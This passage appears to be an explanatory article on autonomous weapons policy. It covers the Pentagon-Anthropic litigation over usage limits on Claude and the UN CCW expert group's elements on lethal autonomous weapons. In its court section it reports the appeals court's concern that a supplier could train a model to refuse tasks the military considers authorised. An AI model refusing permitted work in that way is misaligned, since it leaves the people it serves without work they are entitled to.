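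Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the government's case most directly. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes his post saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service. A military that builds its planning around a model also has good reason to worry that its supplier might object in the middle of a war.

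Both arguments have merit, and they conflict less than they appear to. A manufacturer may reasonably decline to sell a product for a job it thinks the product cannot do, and an army may reasonably buy from someone else. "Any lawful use" also permits more than it may seem to, because existing law probably does not require a person to decide on every strike, and the directive permits autonomous weapons after review. The clause therefore removes the supplier's limit without replacing it.

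### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the procurement law. It counted against the government that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

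The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. It upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reproduces a passage from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, in which she argued that a supplier which openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers.

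The two rulings seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's use of Claude. In the California case, no one disputed that the company had no access to a model once it was running on a national security system. The Washington majority was concerned with how the company designs its models. Both can be right, because a supplier with no access to the current version can still train restrictions into the next one. But this danger is easier to manage than hidden sabotage, because the military could test a new version before relying on it and keep the old one if the new one refused too much.

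The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not ban the company from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

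Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it. They also argued that companies will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

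The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample to predict from.

Meanwhile, the June memo has made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Some contractual limits might survive a narrow reading of the memo, because a promise not to use a model in certain weapons does not obviously let the supplier block anything. Few companies are likely to test that reading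 while Anthropic's case is undecided. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may buy from suppliers that accept any lawful use. The only limits on using those suppliers' models in autonomous weapons would be the law of war and whatever replaces Directive 3000.09.

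## What would the international rules under discussion allow?

International rules could set limits that no single government or supplier can withdraw. States have discussed such rules for 12 years under the CCW, a treaty to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. Its five protocols include rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text, and agreed texts tend to contain only what the most reluctant party will accept. But any text that passes has the agreement of the United States, Russia and China, which a treaty negotiated elsewhere might lack.

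In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its final report, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

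The elements are not binding; the group only recommended that the CCW's parties consider and endorse them. But every party accepted the text, including the states that build most of these weapons, so it is a good guide to what a future agreement might contain.

### Which weapons does paragraph 25 cover?

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons concerned. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS described an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The final version uses the words "is capable of", and the chair put the group's understanding of them on record on the last evening. According to a United Nations transcript, the words refer to what a system is capable of doing, not the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not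 adopt them.

This makes the description broad. A Patriot battery can fire without an operator's approval, so it falls under paragraph 25 even when its crew uses semi-automatic mode and approves every launch. Nor can a manufacturer exempt a drone with the same capability by saying that pilots normally fly it.

The paragraph also distinguishes targets that people have chosen from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A weapon still fits the description if people set its potential targets or their characteristics, so a commander who approves attacks on any tank in a valley is still using an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, is different because the attackers have determined the group themselves, as the chair explained. This implies that a weapon that can attack only such a group is not covered.

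The word "specific" was added late, and another United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria supported it. Without it, a state could have argued that "all enemy tanks" is a group of targets that people have chosen, and most area authorisations would have fallen outside the rules.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people do part of the identifying for every autonomous weapon. A state might argue that its weapon does not "identify" anything because people wrote the target profile, but paragraph 25 would make little sense if that were enough to exclude a weapon.

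The focus on capability also helps classify the drones in Tan's example, where a tank formation scatters before they arrive. If the drones can search for single tanks by themselves, they are autonomous weapons from the start, whatever the officer who launched them intended. However, the chair's explanation is a recorded understanding, not part of the paragraph, and paragraph 25 itself allows for later changes to the description.

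### What did states change in the draft?

The table compares the December draft with the final report on five points. It draws on Human Rights Watch's account and on the chair's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
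| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the use of the weapon must respect | International law, in particular the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's words; only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
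| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No separate requirement | No reference, although the July 2026 draft had required all four |

States deliberately changed the word order on the human role. During the final week's debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control over the weapon's operation, and Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control an army may need. Human Rights Watch, in its statement that week, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked states to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control. States attached it only to judgement, which makes it easier to count a programmed search boundary or a self-destruct timer as control.

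The two sides disagree less than their choice of words suggests. In the same debate, the ICRC agreed that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Limiting where and how long the weapon operates can help them do that, provided that someone knows who is inside the area.

Dropping the requirements of predictability and reliability matters more. The ICRC had called them essential to meaningful human control. A related draft rule, which appears to have survived, prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. An army that used a completely unpredictable weapon would presumably break that rule, but one that has run only three successful trials may sincerely believe it can anticipate the effects. A separate reliability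 requirement would have given other states a reason to ask about test results before anyone used the weapon.

According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia also forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. RBC-Ukraine reports that their delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text. The December draft did not require a person to review each target. Its closest measure was for a human to assess legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could have made that assessment before launch for a whole mission. If this is the requirement that was removed, the text is weaker, but by less than the news coverage implies.

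### Limits on a mission, and a way to end it

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. These restrictions closely match the order a commander gives under area authorisation.

The limit on the number of engagements was still in the draft when the final week began, but the chair left it out of a compromise proposal. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it back, and the ICRC supported them because the number gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation. They had a good case, since in the earlier example of 10 tanks among 400 civilian vehicles, a cap of five attacks in a one-hour search reduced the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from four to between one and two. This limit is also the easiest of the four to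 program and to check afterwards. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions whether it was restored. The limits on area and duration are not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists, so they probably survived in some form.

None of the drafts set a maximum area or time. The ICRC noted that some proposed measures required only that a user *can* limit the weapon, not that the user must do so in each attack. Bangladesh warned that such wording risked making essential safeguards optional, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The drafts' general terms leave each army to set its own time limit, though they are understandable, since no single limit suits both a warship in an empty sea and a drone over a town.

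The December draft said states should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer would be enough, so a weapon that no one can communicate with could comply. A much stricter proposal in the final week would have required that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is true of missile defence, but not of a drone that spends an hour looking for trucks. States could have exempted defensive weapons and kept the stricter rule for weapons that search for targets.

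### The four deployment models under the agreed elements

Paragraph 25 covers weapons under the veto model, and nothing in the elements appears to forbid them. A gun on a warship easily meets the listed limits because it has a small area of fire and a narrow target class. The elements set no minimum time for a veto. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, recorded its understanding that they do not require constant direct human control, and requiring such control for air defence would have broken the consensus. The same gun beside a public road would be just as acceptable under the listed limits, but the general duty to anticipate and limit its effects should stop a careful commander from leaving it in automatic mode.

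Terminal guidance falls outside the elements if the weapon can only follow the target a person picked. The existing law of war would then still govern the 40 seconds during which nobody can call off the attack. If the drone can also look for a new target after losing the old one, it is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, even on missions where the pilot marks the target. The drone's status is less clear if its owner has switched this ability off in the software. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the drone still counts. Armies will probably prefer to say that a disabled function is not a capability. A future agreement would need to settle the point, since restoring the function might take only minutes.

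The elements would clearly allow area authorisation, and they fit it best because their list of limits describes how it works. The commander in the example of the 10 tanks could satisfy the list by naming the valley, a three-hour period and the target class, even if the area included the road. With no cap on attacks, the weapon would then hit about 12 civilian vehicles over the three hours. Only the broader requirement that people anticipate and limit the effects could rule this out, and states already disagree about how much expected civilian harm that requirement permits. The elements would therefore make commanders write orders with definite limits, but would not ensure that the limits are good.

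The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. A swarm of 40 drones that coordinate among themselves might therefore count as one weapon, with one limit on area and duration for the whole swarm. The draft's elements do not appear to restrict how many weapons one person may supervise.

The text largely leaves out software that only proposes targets. Critics quoted in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* complain that the elements do not cover the kind of AI target selection that Israel's army used in Gaza. If a person must approve each strike and an ordinary aircraft carries it out, no weapon engages targets without human intervention. Paragraph 25 does not cover a system that cannot fire until someone presses a button, even if that person has 20 seconds and no independent information, but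 it does cover a carefully limited anti-radar weapon. Governments that want to avoid new rules therefore have a reason to keep human approval but shorten the time allowed for it.

### What would the ICRC add?

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it did little more than restate existing law, so it proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the 1997 convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An earlier draft included a version of this restriction.

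The ban would apply to development as well as use, and it is also meant to address risks outside the battlefield. The ICRC fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. It also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or copy them. These concerns apply even if a professional army could use the weapons lawfully.

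Together, the two additions would greatly change which weapons could be used under area authorisation. The Harpy could still hunt radars, and a drone could still search for tanks. Deveraux's drone barrier against armoured vehicles would be allowed. The version that attacks any group of three or more vehicles would not, because the group could include supply trucks, which are military objectives only because of how they are used. A sentry gun that fires at moving people would be illegal. So would the attacks on retreating soldiers that the UN panel described in Libya, if a Kargu-2 chose its own human targets there.

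The ban would still let a pilot lock a simple terminal guidance drone onto an individual soldier, because that drone would not count as an autonomous weapon. It would therefore not protect a soldier who surrenders after the drone's video link fails. Nor would it cover a list of names that an officer approves for bombing. But it would prohibit the weapons that are worst at recognising surrender, and its limits are clearer than those of any rule about how much human judgement is enough.

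### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership. That would have been enough to start negotiations if the CCW decided by majority vote.

The parties took up the question at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of the cause:

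- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were looking at a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
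- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The GGE now has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

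The change of verb is probably the least important of these concessions, because a group can draft the same article whether it is negotiating or elaborating. Losing the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more. The group is no longer instructed to write rules that forbid anything, and a single state can again object at the end to making the rules binding. Supporters of a treaty did secure a shorter timetable than the five years the United States had wanted.

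### Why do the states disagree?

Russia's delegate said in September that existing international law already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. At the November conference, its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussion.

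The United States likewise considers existing law sufficient. It prefers guidelines to a treaty and proposed a five-year mandate leading to a non-binding agreement, according to *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026), which draws on Reuters. Diplomats described the American delegation as more willing than the Russian one to look for a compromise.

In a September statement, Turkey accepted the elements as a "technical reference" that creates no new obligations, and said they should not become a step towards a binding agreement. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it insisted that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties that each state already has. It wanted to prevent other states from reading the word as evidence that everyone now accepts the duty in question.

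The states that want a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much open. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Panama called human control a moral red line and argued that it is needed to establish who is responsible for a war crime.

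Austria's argument is the strongest of these. The United States and the ICRC both accept the rule of distinction, but they disagree about whether an army may launch a weapon it expects to hit several civilian vehicles. Repeating the rule in a new document would not settle that disagreement. A treaty would help only if it contained specific limits like those dropped from the drafts, and their specificity also makes them the hardest to get past a state with a veto.

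The positions of several governments are less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules, but Moise reports that they supported negotiations without settling the legal form in advance. Germany's foreign ministry told the news site heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and might also accept something else, which fits Moise's account better. China and Ukraine reportedly said they supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Ukraine appears to make large-scale use of weapons that search for their own targets. A protocol based on the September elements would probably let it continue, whereas the ICRC's additions would confine those weapons to targets such as tanks and radars.

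### Could states go round the CCW?

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes it as a call by 163 of the UN's 193 member states to negotiate an instrument. By September, only 76 had supported negotiating binding rules. An "instrument" need not be binding or prohibit anything, so HeadTopics' headline that 163 states want a ban is an overstatement.

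Such a resolution is not binding, but it shows that states have another forum available in the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after three states had blocked consensus. Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines also took their negotiations outside the CCW and wrote their own convention in 1997.

A treaty made without Russia and the United States would not bind them, and they are among the states whose weapons matter most. It could still affect their suppliers, their allies and the armies that buy from them. Supporters of a treaty do not yet have to choose between weak rules that might include the main military powers and stronger rules that those powers would not join at first. They can use the two years to find out whether the GGE will accept any specific limit, and prepare a text for the General Assembly in case it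 does not.

### How could anyone verify the supervision?

Any agreement would be hard to verify because outsiders can see almost nothing of how a weapon is supervised. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its pilot picked the last target, approved attacks anywhere in a valley or had lost contact. The same drone can operate in all three ways, and after an attack there may be nothing left to examine.

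The elements would do little to help other states check how a government's weapons work. The December draft relied on "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, so each army would investigate itself. It encouraged states to share how they conduct legal reviews, but only voluntarily. The traceability requirement, which might have obliged armies to keep usable records, has been dropped. Turkey's wish to keep source code and training data secret is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly how a weapon recognises tanks could learn to disguise them. But without access to the software or the records, other states have to rely on what the government tells them.

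Paragraph 25 makes one part of the task easier because its description depends on capability. Experts could examine a captured drone and establish whether it can choose targets, without knowing who used it or how. They would still not know what it did on a particular day. The ICRC's ban has the reverse problem, because witnesses can see that a drone killed a soldier but not whether a person chose that soldier.

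States could narrow the gap without revealing secrets. An army might record each order, the software version and the operator's actions in a file, then immediately give a neutral body the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The file would stay secret unless an incident led to an inquiry. Investigators could then check it against the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering but could not prove that the original record was accurate.
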